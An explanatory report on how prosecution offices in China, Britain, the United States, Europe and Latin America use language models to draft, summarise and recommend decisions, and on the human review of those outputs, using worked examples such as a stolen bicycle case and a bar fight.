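# Large language models in prosecution offices and the human review of their recommendations

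## What prosecutors decide and what language models add

Prosecutors decide for the state whether a suspect should go to court and for which offence. They work mostly from the police file and the documents they write from it. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a request. Prosecution offices in China, Britain, the United States and elsewhere now use these models to read case files and draft documents. In some offices, the output also includes a machine recommendation, which is a proposed finding, charge or sentence that a prosecutor can adopt.

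Prosecution offices that use language models usually require a human to review the output before it takes effect. In an article by 王 and 李 (2026) for the *Procuratorate Daily*, Gu Xuefei, the chief prosecutor of Shandong province, says the province's digital work rests on the principle that people lead and machines assist. The errors a reviewer has to catch depend on what prosecutors decide and how the program produces its text.

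### One theft case, from police file to sentence

Suppose the police suspect a courier of stealing an electric bicycle from outside a shop. Their file contains the owner's statement, a recording from the shop's camera, a receipt showing the price, a record of the courier's interview and a list of earlier convictions.

In England and the United States, a judge or magistrate decides early in the case whether the courier waits for trial at home or in custody. The prosecutor decides whether to ask for custody and on what grounds, such as a risk that the courier will flee or put pressure on the owner.

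Prosecutors then make the charging decision, which is whether to bring a case and for which offences. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases there, asks whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and, if it does, whether the public interest calls for a prosecution. For theft, the evidence has to show that the courier took the bicycle, that it belonged to someone else, and that the courier acted dishonestly and meant to keep it. The recording may prove only that the courier took it. If the courier told the police that the owner had lent the bicycle, the case depends on whether a court would believe that account.

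Prosecutors never write down much of this reasoning. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, co-written by a former trial attorney, describes a more serious case from New Mexico, in which someone in a fleeing car fired a gun near a sheriff's deputy. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder, but that requires proof of a deliberate intent to kill, which New Mexico's courts do not presume from the firing of a weapon. The deputy's dashboard camera had recorded the sound of shots but no image of the suspect, and no shot had hit the deputy's car. The defence could have argued that the shots were warnings or that the sounds were fireworks. The prosecutor chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carried a comparable sentence and did not require proof of intent to kill. The complaint and the indictment include none of this reasoning, so someone reading only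 those documents could not tell whether anyone had considered it.

The prosecutor also decides which material the defence must receive. In England, this duty of disclosure covers anything that might reasonably weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence. A message from the owner offering to lend the bicycle would qualify, but someone would first have to find it, possibly among thousands of others on a phone.

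If the courier offers to plead guilty, the prosecutor decides whether to insist on the full charge or accept a plea to a lesser one. A guilty plea usually means that the evidence is not tested at trial. The last decision is the sentencing recommendation, the sentence a prosecutor proposes to the court. Countries differ most on this decision. American prosecutors often propose a sentence as part of a plea agreement. English prosecutors point the judge to the sentencing guidelines and the relevant facts, and generally let the judge decide the sentence.

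### The same case in a Chinese procuratorate

A procuratorate is a Chinese state body that approves arrests, prosecutes, proposes sentences and supervises police and courts. Procuratorates prosecuted 176,958 people for theft in 2025, more than for any other offence except dangerous driving, according to *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), the annual work report of the national body, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (SPP).

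The courier's case would reach the procuratorate sooner than an English suspect's case reaches the CPS, because Chinese police need the procuratorate's approval for an "arrest", which means continued custody before trial. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China’s Criminal Justice System*, Guo and Yang (2025) describe the test in Article 81 of the Criminal Procedure Law. There must be evidence of a crime, a likely sentence of imprisonment or worse, and a danger that bail could not prevent. The dangers listed in the law are new offences, harm to national security or public order, interference with evidence or witnesses, retaliation, and suicide or flight. Guo and Yang consider the danger condition the hardest to apply consistently because officials interpret "social danger" differently.

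Procuratorates often refuse arrests and prosecutions. In 2025 they approved the arrest of 664,000 people and refused it for 326,000; they prosecuted 1.4 million and decided against prosecuting 347,000. The work report describes one refusal in the case of a 2009 robbery and double killing in Gansu. After reading the file closely, prosecutors refused the arrest because the suspect's confession contradicted itself and two bloodstains came from neither the suspect nor the victims. In December 2024 a DNA match led the police to two other people, whom a court convicted in February 2026. If the prosecutors had relied on a summary that omitted the bloodstains, they would have had only one of their two grounds for refusal.

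Unlike the CPS, China's procuratorate also supervises the police before trial and the court after it, while being a party to the case. In 2025 procuratorates had the police drop 44,000 cases that should not have been opened, and they challenged 5,778 criminal judgments they considered wrong.

Most suspects now go through the plea-leniency procedure, under which a person who admits the offence and accepts punishment can expect a lighter sentence. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) and the SPP revised the guidance on it with three ministries on 30 April 2026. According to the text in Xinhua's *关于认罪认罚从宽，“两高三部”印发指导意见* (2026), a suspect admits the offence by confessing truthfully and voluntarily, without disputing the alleged facts. Once the case has reached the procuratorate, the suspect accepts punishment by agreeing to its sentencing recommendation and signing a statement to that effect. The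 procedure is available for every offence and does not change the standard of proof. The procuratorate must have a duty lawyer present at the signing even if the suspect has declined the lawyer's help. It must also notify the defence or duty lawyer before the signing, at least five days ahead in a case meant for ordinary trial and three days ahead in one meant for summary trial.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin) reports that plea leniency is used in 87% of criminal cases. The SPP's own figure for 2025 is 84.8% of suspects, or 1.41 million people (单, 2026, *最高检：牵头研究制定专门意见，全面准确贯彻落实宽严相济刑事政策*). Only 3.1% of these cases led to an appeal, so a higher court rarely reviews a sentence that a prosecutor first proposed.

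Under Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law, a court in a plea-leniency case "generally should" adopt the charge and sentence that the procuratorate proposes. The exceptions are cases where the conduct is not a crime, the plea is involuntary, the defendant denies the facts, the charge does not match what the trial finds, or something else threatens a fair trial. If the proposed sentence is clearly inappropriate, the procuratorate may adjust it. If it does not, or if the adjusted proposal is still clearly inappropriate, the court decides the sentence itself.

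This wording dates from October 2018, when the law was last amended according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*, and it is still in force. On 2 November 2026 the national legislature gave a first reading to a draft amendment. Xinhua's reporters 孙, 李 and 刘 (2026) describe it in *禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改*. Under the draft, the duty to adopt would arise only after the court had found the plea voluntary, the signed statement genuine and lawful, and the proposed sentence appropriate. Officials would also have to record the signing. The law professor Xiang Yan told the reporters that this would return the final say on sentence to the courts.

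Wu and Lin describe how Shanghai prosecutors may show a suspect the sentence predicted by the 206 system, the city's AI system for criminal cases, during plea negotiations. The predicted sentence can then pass into the sentencing recommendation and the statement the suspect signs. Under the present rule, the court should generally adopt that recommendation. The prosecutor's review is the first check on the prediction and, in many cases, probably the most thorough.

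### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it: P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂), and so on to the last token. Developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training on examples and graded answers teaches it to follow instructions.

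In the bicycle case, a model asked to summarise the file may reach the words "the suspect left by the" and find "side entrance" a likely continuation, because reports of thefts often mention one. If the file does not record how the suspect left, nothing in the calculation itself prevents the model from writing this, and the unsupported sentence reads like the true ones around it. Training makes models better at keeping to the documents and admitting gaps, and newer models invent less. But the same calculation produces fluent text whether the content is right or wrong, so a reviewer cannot treat fluency as a sign of accuracy.

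The New Atlantis invites readers to give the news report of the New Mexico shooting to two commercial chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, and ask each for a charging memorandum. Both will cite New Mexico statutes in professional form, but one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault. Each is also likely to invent facts, such as body camera footage when there was only a dashboard camera. This demonstration does not measure an error rate, and the news report was itself partly wrong. Still, the chatbots may invent body camera footage because American police reports mention it so often.

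With retrieval, a search program looks through a database of statutes, judgments or guidance for passages relevant to the request before the model writes. A common method turns the request and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar lists, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the request's. The program then gives the model those passages along with the request. The model no longer has to reconstruct a statute from its training, and when the law changes, the office can update the database without retraining the model. Retrieval also makes source tracing possible, which means linking a generated statement to the passage of the file or the law it was drawn from.

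Source tracing does not catch every error. The search may miss the governing provision or return a repealed one, and the model may misstate a passage it has just received. A legal database contains only law, so it cannot expose a factual error like the imaginary body camera. To catch that, the system has to search the case file as well, and somebody has to follow the link. The objection in The New Atlantis is that language models leave no audit trail for their conclusions. Source tracing answers this objection for single statements, but a link does not explain the model's choice between murder and assault.

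### Older systems under the same name

Press reports use "AI prosecutor" for both language models and much older programs. Guo and Yang recount that China had a computer system to assist with sentencing by 1993. A court in Shandong worked with technology companies on sentencing software in 2006. The simplest older systems apply rules or scores that people wrote. The procuratorate in Yuncheng, Shanxi province, built one for the "social danger" test. It uses 60 indicators, covering the offence and the suspect's later conduct and physical and mental condition, and sorts them into five levels of risk, each with its own score. An official enters the information, the program produces a score and a risk level, and an official makes the decision.

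Statistical systems take their weights from past cases instead. Developers trained the 206 system's search for similar cases on earlier verdicts. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

These programs can be badly wrong. An official may enter a false value, the people who set the weights may have set them badly, and past verdicts may carry old prejudices into new cases. But a program that can return only a score or a number of months cannot invent a witness. A language model can work directly from the case file, without an official filling in a form, and can give reasons for its proposal. Those reasons are also generated text, and may have little to do with how the model reached the proposal. A reviewer checks a score by checking its inputs and weights, but has to check every factual sentence in a language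 model's draft.

Language models and older systems can both produce documents. Jiangsu's assistance system, which dates from 2018 or earlier, already generated interrogation outlines, indictments and sentencing recommendations. Offices can also combine the two, using a language model to extract the facts and an older formula to calculate the sentence. The word "model" does not always mean a language model. The SPP's work report counts 837 "supervision models" that produced 350,200 leads in 2025, but these are mostly routines that compare sets of records for signs of unlawful conduct.

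### What kinds of evidence exist

Tenders, the notices inviting companies to bid for a contract, are good evidence of what an office wanted and what it was willing to pay, but they are not evidence that the product worked or that anyone used it.

Official figures and official press cover actual use, but the bodies that report it also have an interest in its success. The *Procuratorate Daily*, for example, belongs to the SPP. There is little reason to doubt 王 and 李's report that Shandong's procuratorates used language models such as Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen from June 2024. Their account of five prosecutors demonstrating the tools at a conference is weaker evidence of how the tools perform on an ordinary day. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the work of prosecution services* (2025) draws on a questionnaire answered by members from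 31 states, most of whom reported no general use or only early development. Surveys of officials like this one have a different weakness, because they can miss a prosecutor who opens a public chatbot without telling anyone, which The New Atlantis says anyone in the workflow can do.

Court rulings are the strongest evidence that a particular error happened, because a judge has usually heard from the lawyer responsible and examined the document. But they are a poor guide to how often errors happen, since unnoticed mistakes never reach a ruling.

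Experiments can show whether a machine recommendation changes decisions. Researchers give the same case to two groups, show the recommendation to only one, and compare their decisions. If people were assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference is probably due to the recommendation. These experiments are less realistic than actual casework because the decisions don't affect real defendants and the participants are often students.

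Fieldwork (interviews and observation inside offices) gets closest to daily practice, but it depends on the office's permission and usually covers few places. Wu and Lin combine it with data from Shanghai's procuratorate. In those data, judges accepted 75.8% of sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The system may have improved the recommendations. Prosecutors may also have used it more in routine cases, where judges would have agreed anyway, or judges may have deferred to a figure they knew came from the system. The percentages alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives some reason to suspect deference, at least among prosecutors, who found it hard to depart from a number once they had seen it on the screen.

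## Tasks given to language models in prosecution offices outside China

Few prosecution offices outside China report asking a language model to recommend a decision. Most of those that use one give it work further removed from the decision. The tasks fall into four groups, ordered from furthest from the decision to closest: clerical work, drafting, summarising and searching evidence, and recommending a decision.

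In the case of the courier and the electric bicycle, clerical work would include typing out the recorded interview or blacking out the owner's address, and anyone can check the result against the original. Drafting would include a letter telling the owner when the trial starts, and whoever signs it already knows what it must contain. A summary of the file, or a search of the owner's phone for messages about the bicycle, is harder to check. Both are meant to save the prosecutor from reading everything, so the prosecutor has nothing at hand that would show what is missing. A recommendation would be "charge theft" or "the evidence is too weak".

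The scale measures how much a prosecutor relies on the output when deciding the case. It has little to do with technical difficulty, and a single program, such as Microsoft Copilot, can do all four tasks.

### Letters at the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has published an unusually detailed transparency record from August 2025, *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, about a tool that drafts letters and emails to people outside the service. Staff previously wrote this correspondence in Word and copied in the case details by hand, which could introduce errors. The CPS considered a program without a language model but decided that letters depend too much on context. It built the tool with the company NTT Data on OpenAI's GPT-4, which it runs through Microsoft's cloud service in Britain.

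The tool takes the details for a letter from the CPS's case management system. Fixed rules match the case to one of the service's standard templates, and if the rules don't identify a single template, GPT-4 chooses one. The tool fills in the mandatory information, and GPT-4 rewrites complicated legal wording in plain language. The draft opens in a text editor, where a member of staff corrects it and adds details specific to the case. Other staff review and approve the letter before it is sent. Once the letter is final, the tool deletes its copy of the data.

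At the time of the record, 30 people were using the tool in a trial phase. They had made 230 requests totaling about 444,000 tokens, of which some 424,000 were input and fewer than 20,000 were output. An average request therefore contained about 1,850 tokens of instructions and case details, and the model returned 86 tokens, or roughly 65 words. Since this is closer to the length of a paragraph than a letter, the templates probably supplied most of the text, although the average would also be low if users often asked the model only to choose a template.

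So a reviewer has little generated text to check. A wrong template could be harder to notice than a wrong sentence, because every sentence in the letter might be correct for some other case. For example, a victim can usually ask the CPS to reconsider when it drops a case, but a letter built on the template for a changed hearing date would leave this out.

According to the record, the tool has no effect on prosecution decisions. This seems right for letters, since they are sent out of the office and nobody uses them to decide the case. The record lists invented content as a main risk, and training, audits and the staff's own checks as the safeguards against it. The CPS also compared the tool with manual drafting, but the record does not include the results.

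The pilot was tiny for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecuted more than 485,000 cases in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026). The report still describes the service as "actively piloting AI in a number of areas".

### Copilot and other general assistants

More than 400 CPS staff tried Copilot in a pilot that ended in August 2024. They used it for everyday tasks such as summarising emails and analysing spreadsheets, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom*, an overview of AI in criminal justice as of September 2025. These tasks are mostly clerical, but using Copilot to summarise a police file would bear much more directly on a prosecutor's decision. The CPS concluded that Copilot shortened administrative work and projected from the pilot that it could save thousands of hours across the organisation.

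In May 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) gave notice that it planned to buy Copilot, arguing that it would be better value than custom-built AI. It terminated the procurement that December, and its official entry, *Microsoft Co-Pilot* (2025), gives no reason. Staff may still be using Copilot, because the CPS could have obtained licences another way.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) says in its annual report that new digital tools saved 3.4 million hours in 2025–26, but it does not describe any of them as a language model. The total may also be wrong. It equals more than 400 hours for each of the roughly 8,000 staff, about a quarter of a working year, yet the savings listed for individual tools are only 235,000 hours from a casework app and 4,600 from a task management app. The report also mentions an automated service that handled 3.2 million emails. Adding the emails to the listed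 hours gives 3.4 million, so the CPS may have counted each email as an hour saved.

New Zealand's Crown Law, the government's legal office, was at a similar stage to the CPS in October 2025. Crown Law (2025) lists three generative AI services that the office was testing in small groups, including Google's Gemini and Copilot, for which it had five licences. The office also advises the government on other areas of law, so the tests may have involved little prosecution work.

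Prosecutors can also come across language models that their office did not provide, so a list of official tools would not include every use. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent case in April 2026 when deciding to continue a prosecution, and the citation reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search.

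Police do some of the clerical work before prosecutors receive the file. Bedfordshire Police uses a program called DocDefender to black out personal information in documents before they go to the CPS. The Home Office has funded a scheme through which other forces can buy similar software. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports an expected saving of up to 80% of redaction time, not a measured one.

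The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes large frauds in Britain, plans to automate translation and transcription and to launch an "AI roadmap", according to its *Business Plan 2026-27*. Disclosure in fraud cases is a much larger job because there are so many documents to search, and British reforms will give prosecutors AI tools for it. Experts in Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* expect the reforms to ease the burden on investigators and to change what prosecutors and defence lawyers fight about. One likely dispute is whether the program searched for the right thing.

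### County prosecutors in the United States

In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, from October 2026, Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, describes how his office uses AI to review evidence. He gives the example of five officers with body cameras who attend a call for 45 minutes, which produces 225 minutes of video for the prosecutor. Software turns the speech into searchable text and flags passages that may be relevant, and a prosecutor then watches those passages.

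Watching the minutes that the software marks is a check on what it found, but not on the rest of the recording. If it marks 20 minutes of a 225-minute recording, the other 205 may contain a suspect's muffled remark that the other person started the fight, which the transcript has garbled or left out.

Prosecutors short of time have always skipped footage, and software may help them choose better which footage to watch. Searching by meaning can also find things that a keyword search misses. An executive at Luminance, which sells such software to lawyers, gives the example of witnesses who saw a man with a dog. A keyword search for "dog" misses the witness who wrote "German shepherd". The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice quotes the executive in its account of a London defence team that used Luminance before a murder trial. The example comes from a vendor, and a prosecution office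 would still need to know how often the search misses something in its own files.

Salt Lake County's prosecutors also use AI for legal research, within closed systems to protect case information, and must read and verify the source material themselves. Managers have used AI to rehearse difficult conversations with employees. The office does not use it to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions. According to Gill, the office therefore uses AI to search evidence but not for some of the drafting, which comes earlier on the scale. An invented case in a motion can embarrass the office in public, because the motion goes to a judge under a lawyer's name, while a missed passage of video may never be noticed. An office that worries mainly about visible errors could therefore be stricter about drafting than about searching, even though a missed passage may do more harm to the defendant.

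The district attorney's and public defender's offices in Ventura County, California, both use AI cautiously, according to *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (Pacific Coast Business Times, 2026). KSL reports that Mike Holley, the district attorney of Montgomery County, Texas, believes the benefits of AI are already evident in actual prosecutions.

Drafting charges would be a much bigger step for an American office. In an essay republished by Practice Source, Judge Schlegel imagines an office where an AI system works through the new cases overnight. By morning it has sorted them, assessed the strength of the evidence, recommended charges and drafted the charging documents. It has also searched the police records for evidence that favours the defence, which American prosecutors must disclose even when only the police know about it. The system flags missing interviews, as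 well as surveillance footage that a report mentions but the file lacks.

This is a thought experiment, but the drafting would need no new technology. The New Atlantis showed that public chatbots will already write a charging memorandum from a news report. It would be harder to connect a model to complete police records and find out how often its proposals are wrong.

Schlegel doubts that current systems can reliably identify the evidence that matters to the defence. A small inconsistency between two statements may be decisive in one case and irrelevant in another, depending on what the defence will argue. A system that flagged every inconsistency would make the important one hard to find among the trivial ones.

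### Prosecution services in Europe

The United Kingdom did not take part in the October 2025 survey by the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors. Most states that did reported little or no use, but the exceptions span the full range of tasks. The table classifies some of these exceptions by the task that comes closest to a decision.

| Country | Task closest to a decision | What the AI does | Stage |
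|---|---|---|---|
| France | Recommending | Predicts outcomes in routine traffic cases | Experiment |
| Latvia | Recommending | Supports consistent decisions in petty cases such as minor theft | In development |
| Austria | Searching evidence | Analyses large data sets during investigations | In use |
| Czechia | Summarising | Copilot helps with document analysis | In use |
| Luxembourg | Summarising | Copilot helps with document analysis, structure and wording | In use, open to all prosecutors |
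| Finland | Drafting | Copilot helps with tasks that involve only public material | Individual experiments |
| Ireland | Clerical work | A language model finds personal details to black out | Proposed pilot |
| Germany, Hungary | None | Prosecutors do not use AI | None |

The survey asked about AI in general, so some of these systems may not be language models, although Copilot and the model in the Irish proposal are. Access to Copilot is weak evidence of what prosecutors do with it, and Belgium made it available without training anyone. Denmark's answer describes only what the rules permit, which is that prosecutors may use general AI tools to develop a strategy or predict an outcome, but not to make the decision.

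The French experiments come closest to a machine recommendation. A program predicts the outcome of common, repetitive traffic cases, and a prosecutor has to verify and approve the prediction. The experiments cover only offences where the driver's state of mind hardly matters. If a camera recorded a car at 80 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone, there is little to dispute. In the New Mexico shooting, by contrast, the choice between attempted murder and assault depended on what the suspect intended. Accurate predictions in speeding cases would be poor evidence that the program could handle a case like the shooting.

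French prosecutors are also testing whether AI can write official requests, such as an application to search a home or tap a phone. The experiment uses closed case files, and a prosecutor checks and completes each text. This task is much more demanding than writing a CPS letter, because a wiretap application has to give grounds for suspicion and the model has to choose which facts from the file to include. The prosecutor has to know the file to judge that choice. France reports considerable time savings, but the survey has no figures for them. Checking might take longer in a live case, because a mistake could lead to an unlawful search.

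Latvia's prosecutor general's office is developing AI to make decisions more consistent in petty cases like the courier's, where prosecutors already follow standard protocols. Consistency is a reasonable aim for small thefts, since two people who stole similar bicycles should not be treated differently because different prosecutors handled their cases. But a system that grouped cases by offence and value would wrongly treat a courier who said the owner had lent the bicycle the same as one who admitted taking it.

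The respondents did not report concerns that their present use of AI could bias prosecutors or weaken their independence. According to the survey, this is because they generally use AI for supporting tasks, which do not raise such concerns. That explanation is reasonable for transcription but less convincing for Austria's evidence analysis or Copilot's summaries.

### Latin America and the classification by risk

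Many prosecution offices in Latin America use AI without internal rules or national laws to govern it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026), a study for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas in Santiago. The study mainly offers guidance and does not tally which offices use which AI tools.

Fiscal HeredIA, developed by Chile's public prosecution service, is a clear example of a system for searching evidence. It reads large volumes of documents, picks out people, bank accounts, email addresses and telephone numbers, and links related information across them. It can search by meaning and by exact text at the same time. Investigators need both, because a telephone number has to match digit for digit, while two witnesses may describe the same meeting in different words.

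According to Pizarro Zúñiga, AI could also identify the offence in a new complaint, estimate whether the case is viable and suggest closing it, for instance because the time limit for prosecution has passed. Each closure ends a victim's case, even if offices regard it as routine. The law reserves most of these decisions for prosecutors, although in practice support staff make many of them. If no prosecutor was really involved, someone could challenge the decision as invalid.

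The study proposes that offices sort their uses of AI by risk. It would prohibit systems that replace the prosecutor in a substantive decision. High-risk uses include helping prosecutors choose charges, request custody and decide whether to prosecute. Scheduling, digitising and anonymising documents carry a low risk. Most of this matches the four-step scale, but the study also puts summaries in the high-risk group when prosecutors can use them to build their theory of the case or choose a strategy.

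### A summary that settles the charge

Suppose two men fight outside a bar in Leeds and one breaks the other's jaw. A prosecutor asks a language model for a one-page summary of the 180-page police file. According to the summary, the suspect punched the victim once, two witnesses saw it, a hospital record confirms the fracture, and the suspect admitted the punch in interview. Each statement is true and links to the right page.

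The suspect also told the police that the other man had come at him with a bottle (page 112), and a taxi driver's statement mentions a bottle lying on the pavement. The summary omits both details.

In English law, self-defence is a complete defence to assault, and once the evidence raises it, the prosecution has to disprove it. A prosecutor who has read only the summary will ask whether the evidence can prove the punch and the injury, and will probably charge. But because of what is on page 112, the prosecutor also has to ask whether a court could be sure that the suspect was not defending himself. The answer may still be yes, but it depends on the bottle, the taxi driver and where everyone was standing.

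The summary proposed no charge, so it is not formally a machine recommendation, but it has the same effect on a prosecutor who reads nothing else. It is also harder to resist than an open recommendation, because a prosecutor who reads "charge him with assault" may ask why, while a list of true facts does not prompt that question. Source tracing does not reveal omitted facts, because they have no links to follow.

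A model could leave out the bottle for ordinary reasons. Cutting 180 pages to one removes more than 99% of the text, and the suspect's claim may take up two lines of a long interview. The taxi driver's bottle is even easier to omit because its relevance is clear only when someone connects it with the interview. Some systems summarise a long file in parts, so the model never processes both pages together. Schlegel's point about the defence's argument also applies here, since the value of one piece of evidence depends on the rest of the case.

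Human summaries also leave things out. English police officers already write a summary for the CPS, and an officer who believes the suspect is guilty may give the bottle no more space than the model did. A model's summary could help if the prosecutor compared it with the officer's and noticed a difference. Much depends on what the new summary replaces. A prosecutor who used to read the interview and now reads only a summary loses a chance to find what is on page 112, but a prosecutor who never had time for the interview loses nothing and may gain something.

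What the prosecutor asks the model to do also matters. A prosecutor could ask it to list, with page numbers, everything the suspect said that might amount to a defence, and then to find any other evidence that bears on it. This task is narrower than "summarise the file", and the result is easier to check. The model could still miss something, but the prosecutor would at least have asked about self-defence before deciding.

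Pizarro Zúñiga is therefore right to classify a summary by what the prosecutor does with it. This means an office cannot assign a general assistant such as Copilot to one risk group when it buys the licences, because the same program may summarise both an email about annual leave and a suspect's interview. Finland avoids the problem with a broad rule: prosecutors may not put confidential material into AI tools or draft official decisions with them, according to the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors. The rule should keep the bar fight case out of Copilot, but it also rules out most of the reading a prosecutor would want help with.

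## How China's procuratorates use language models on a case file

Many Chinese procuratorates give a language model the whole police file, whereas Finland's prosecutors may not put confidential material into AI tools. The model reads the scanned pages, points out contradictions and drafts the report in which the prosecutor proposes a decision. Some systems also propose a sentence. Because the same program handles both the clerical work and the recommendation, a mistake in reading a page can affect what it recommends.

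### The 206 system and the Pudong "AI prosecutor"

Shanghai had software for criminal cases, called the 206 system, before it had language models. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), the city's High People's Court developed the system with the technology company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards the software should apply.

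The project initially aimed to make criminal cases more uniform, partly by automatically checking that the file contained each required piece of evidence. A Shanghai police officer said in 2019 that the software made it impossible for police to omit evidence or create false evidence. The claim about omissions is plausible for items on the checklist, but checking that the file contains a witness statement does not establish whether the witness lied.

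The 206 system also searches for similar cases, using the 50 or more variables mentioned earlier, and predicts sentences. Developers trained it on the punishment the law allows, the benchmark sentence before adjustments and the sentence the court imposed in past cases, along with the circumstances that can raise or lower a sentence. iFlyTek has since supplied similar systems to Anhui, Shanxi, Guizhou and other provinces.

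The "AI prosecutor" in press reports is a different program. Bos reports in *China Rolls Out AI Prosecutor* that researchers built and tested it at the procuratorate of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It ran on a standard computer and could reportedly charge suspects with the eight most common crimes at 97% accuracy. The article does not define accuracy. If the researchers compared the program's choices with charges that prosecutors had already brought, the figure measures agreement with those prosecutors, even where they were wrong. Choosing among eight charges is also easier than deciding whether the evidence supports any charge.

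The project's lead scientist, Shi Yong, said existing tools such as the 206 system were not used in charging or in suggesting sentences. This conflicts with the Blavatnik School's account and with Wu and Lin's fieldwork, in which prosecutors could show suspects the sentence the 206 system predicted. Shi may have had an earlier version in mind, or may have understated the role of older tools to make the new one stand out.

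The 206 system started from checklists and past verdicts, and the Pudong program chose charges from a short list, so neither began as a language model.

### What Shanghai has ordered

The most detailed description of a newer system is a Shanghai tender, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, which sets out the requirements for a 2026 upgrade of the city procuratorate's existing language model system. The winning bidder must finish by 31 July 2027, so many of the functions described here may not exist yet.

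An earlier project covered dangerous driving, intentional injury and theft. The upgrade has to process the full police file for these offences and for nine more groups:

- drug trafficking and related drug offences
- "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public order offence
- fraud
- assisting online crime
- concealing the proceeds of crime
- causing a serious traffic accident
- intentional damage to property
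- illegal business operations
- luring people into prostitution, providing a place for it or acting as a go-between

Eight "agents", or language models set up to perform a task in several steps, carry out most of the work on criminal cases. They prepare files, recognise their contents, sort documents, assist with interrogations, review evidence, draft documents, search legal knowledge and check police procedure. The term "agent" is loose for some of them, because tasks such as unpacking a compressed file do not require a language model.

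### From the scanned page to the contradiction

Suppose the courier's case came to a Shanghai prosecutor after the upgrade. The police would send scans of the owner's statement, the receipt, the interview record and the earlier convictions, along with images from the shop's camera. The preparation agent would check the scans for blur or tilt and convert the files to a standard format. The recognition agent would then turn the images into text.

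Shanghai's present language model cannot interpret images, so the tender calls for an additional model that can recognise seals and handwritten signatures. An unsigned interview record may be defective, and a text-only transcript might not show that the signature is missing.

The sorting agent has to distinguish at least 200 types of document and give each one a descriptive name. The prosecutor can then read the file in the police's order, in a tidied order or grouped by type of evidence. A sorting error could hide something important. If the agent filed the owner's messages as an attachment to the receipt, a prosecutor looking under electronic data would not find them. The system also has to alert the prosecutor to documents nobody has opened, so the prosecutor might still find them.

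Next the system extracts the people, times, places, actions and types of evidence. The company must first use a language model to extract 3,407 kinds of detail from 3.74 million documents in past cases. It has to extract 528 kinds from dangerous-driving files but only 25 from files on illegal business operations. Even among common offences, a list of details works best for facts that appear in nearly every case, such as the value of a stolen bicycle, and less well for less predictable ones, such as the courier's claim that the owner had lent it.

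For each alleged fact, the system proposes a conclusion, lists the evidence and points out doubts, with links to the file. It looks for inconsistencies in times and property and for reasons to doubt a witness. It should therefore compare the courier's claim with the owner's statement. But if the police never copied the owner's messages, the file would contain nothing to contradict the owner.

*当检察监督装上“数智大脑”* (Jiading procuratorate, 2026) describes a theft case in Shanghai's Jiading district that depended on data from a phone. A prosecutor loaded the data into an analysis platform, which sorted several hundred thousand items in minutes. This work would previously have taken almost a week. The prosecutor noticed repeated transfers of 5,200 and 1,314 yuan between the suspect, Li, and an online friend. These amounts are common romantic gifts in China because the numbers sound like declarations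 of love.

The prosecutor suspected a romance fraud and asked the police to investigate. They found that Li had hidden a marriage and children from the friend and, with an accomplice, had obtained more than 550,000 yuan. A court sentenced Li to 13 years for theft and fraud. The procuratorate attributes the platform's results to rules and link analysis and does not mention a language model. The prosecutor, rather than the platform, made the important inference. A similar search of the courier's phone might find the owner's offer to lend the bicycle, if someone thought to look for it.

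### Questions for the suspect

Chinese prosecutors themselves question suspects before deciding whether to prosecute. In the Shanghai design, the interrogation agent drafts questions for each suspect based on the facts and contradictions in the file. For the courier, it might suggest asking when the owner lent the bicycle, who else knew and how the courier opened the lock.

The system is also meant to assist during the interrogation. Speech recognition transcribes the answers, and the agent compares them with the file. If it detects a contradiction in the suspect's account, it displays an alert and suggests a follow-up question. The software then drafts the interrogation record, and the prosecutor can trace each passage of the transcript back to the recording.

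This function can change the evidence, because the answer to a suggested question enters the record and becomes part of the case in later stages. Asking whether any messages about the loan existed could help the courier. But if the agent misheard an answer, it could prompt the prosecutor to press a contradiction that wasn't there, which could harm the courier. Someone could later use the recording to correct the error, but a repeat interrogation would still be affected by the first one.

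### The draft report and the proposed sentence

The evidence-review agent summarises each item of evidence, assesses what it proves and checks it against the legal requirements. Shanghai wants a separate module for each of the twelve offence groups. The prosecutor can edit the text, add or remove documents and confirm each passage.

The prosecutor can also select documents and tell the model what to analyse. In the courier's case, the prosecutor could select the two statements and ask what each says about permission to use the bicycle. This is more like the narrow question about self-defence in the bar fight than a request to "summarise the file".

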